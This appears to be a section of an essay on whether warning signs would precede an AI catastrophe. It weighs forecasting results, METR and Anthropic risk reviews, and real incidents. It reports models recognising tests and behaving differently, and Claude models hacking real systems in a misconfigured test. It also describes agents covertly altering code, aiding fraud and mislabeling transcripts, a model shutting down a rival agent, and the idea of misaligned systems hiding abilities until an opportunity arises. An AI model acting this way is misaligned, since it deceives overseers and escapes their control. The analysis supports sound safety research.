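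Later evidence gives only limited support to the idea that models behave well for strategic reasons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may recognize a test and change its behavior. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect the reverse. Models that scored better in tests also tended to behave better in real use.

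This is a good reason to think that tests are still informative about current models. It is weaker evidence about a system waiting for a real opportunity, because that system would also behave well in everyday use.

### Too little time for accidents

Warnings could also fail to appear because AI improved too quickly. Before AI could destroy civilization, there would presumably be a period in which it could kill many thousands of people but not everyone. Suppose disasters happen once every five years on average during that period.

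| Length of the period | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 86% |
| 5 years | 63% |
| 2.5 years | 39% |
| 1 year | 18% |

The chance of an escalating pair would be lower still. But fast progress might also make accidents more common, as companies rushed to use poorly tested systems. If disasters averaged one a year instead, even a one-year period would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

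AI development seems to be speeding up. Four researchers from the evaluator METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, their central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. They attribute most of the increase to AI's own contribution to the research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the estimate.

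Warnings would still be likely if progress doubled in speed. In the table, this shortens a ten-year period to five and reduces the chance of a disaster from 86% to 63%. Warnings become unlikely only if progress keeps accelerating. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks a naive reading of some evidence implies extreme superintelligence within a year. According to the article, even among people who worry about such risks, most expect them to be a few years away.

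### Harm that builds up

A catastrophe might follow many small disruptions without a pair of escalating disasters among them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. In the "decisive" case, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the "accumulative" case, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, false information might erode trust in elections while cyberattacks weaken infrastructure and automation destabilizes the economy, each making the others harder to deal with.

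Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience. Each year AI-related disruptions remove 12 and repairs restore 8. After 15 years it has 40 left, and a shock that removes 45 would destroy it, although the same shock in the first year would have left it with 55. Because the yearly disruptions never grew, someone watching for larger disasters would have seen nothing unusual.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that damage outpaces repair. In the example, resilience would never decline if repairs restored 12 units a year, and people often put more effort into repairs as damage becomes obvious. Collapse would also have to last a million years to meet the study's definition of existential catastrophe. Gradual weakening could plausibly cause a terrible collapse, but it is harder to see why survivors would never rebuild unless something prevented them, such as AI that people no longer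 controlled.

For this kind of risk, two measures would be more useful than the size of the largest disaster: how long hospitals, banks and power companies take to recover from disruptions, and whether they could still operate if their AI systems failed.

### The case for visible failures

Many people expect weak or careless systems to fail before a strong and careful one succeeds. Ume and Teshi, both in the concerned group, gave versions of this view when the organizers asked for the skeptics' best arguments. Ume wrote that dangers would be apparent before they became critical, and Teshi wrote that people would have time to learn by trial and error before anyone built an AI that could defeat humanity.

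The argument is stronger if there are many different systems. Suppose 100 misaligned systems each have a 3% chance of acting too soon. If they are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one reveals itself by doing so. But if they are all copies of one model, they may make the same decision, and the chance could be close to 3%.

Some AI systems have already failed visibly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

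Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but the first search missed it and the company discovered it only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So a failure can leave a clear record and still go unnoticed for months.

People also disagree about what such failures mean. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence in the high-profile cases that agents act of their own volition, but accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that its incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the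 company could have handled this better. Both explanations may be partly right. The incidents are weaker evidence of bad goals because the models had been told to hack and had not identified the targets as real. They still show that a simple human mistake can lead to real break-ins.

Fixing visible failures could also make later warnings rarer. In a hypothetical group of 100 models, 90 are safe, eight are misaligned and careless, and two are misaligned and patient. If developers catch and remove the eight careless ones, the misaligned share falls from 10% to about 2%. That is a large improvement, but the two remaining misaligned models are the least likely to give any warning.

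### Signals that need no deaths

Several of the study's signals would not require anyone to die. The table compares some of them with the escalating pair, using each group's median forecasts.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating pair, in-depth | 5% | 17% / 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
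| METR finds dangerous abilities, in-depth | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The computing needed for top performance in a major field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election on its own | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |

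The second row is the "ARC Evals" question, where the answer is yes only if leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics would become ten times as worried after a yes, almost as large a change as after the escalating pair, and they thought a yes was four times as likely as the pair.

Counting both its flash and in-depth versions, this question was the best for narrowing disagreement in 49 of the 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The next best question came first in seven. For example, Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%, would rise to 30.5% if METR found the abilities and fall to 19.4% if it did not, while Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, would barely move. The gap between them would widen in the first case and narrow in the second. Both thought the second much more likely, so they could expect to end up slightly closer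 together.

People could still disagree about what a yes meant. James, a skeptic, pointed out that the models might only barely have all three abilities, and that a yes would not require them to use those abilities or anyone to be harmed. Zoe, in the concerned group, would have been a little less worried, because a yes would show that evaluators were good enough to reveal the problem by 2030. Xander would have raised a 35% estimate to 45% because dangerous AI would be closer.

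A negative answer has a different weakness, because if a system has reason to behave well until it can succeed, it may also have reason to hide what it can do. The concerned group's drop to 22.8% makes sense only if evaluators would probably have found the abilities had they existed.

METR has since tested models with the companies' help. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This risk is closely related to the 2023 question, though agents inside a company don't have to survive on their own outside it.

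Laboratory demonstrations are easier to produce but less persuasive. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts to influence later results. Researchers can repeat these experiments under different conditions, which they can't do with a disaster. But one of the 2023 questions was about at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations, in different fields, of AI models adopting subgoals such as gaining resources. The answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either camp. Ume thought such behavior was not very difficult to demonstrate, so another demonstration would add little.

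### Low harm and low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognize tests more often than anyone has noticed.

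In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

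It matters why risk is low, because models' limited ability may not last. A ten-year-old who has never crashed a car has not shown that they will drive safely at 18. If models have done little harm because they could not do more, their record is weak evidence about how safe more capable successors will be. Models that had the ability and the chance to cause a disaster but did not would provide better evidence, although a misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity could behave the same way.

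Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Risk estimates can rise without a disaster. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August because of how its models behaved in controlled tests. In one test, the model Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

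Warning signs may reach the public late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review on November 5, nearly four months later.
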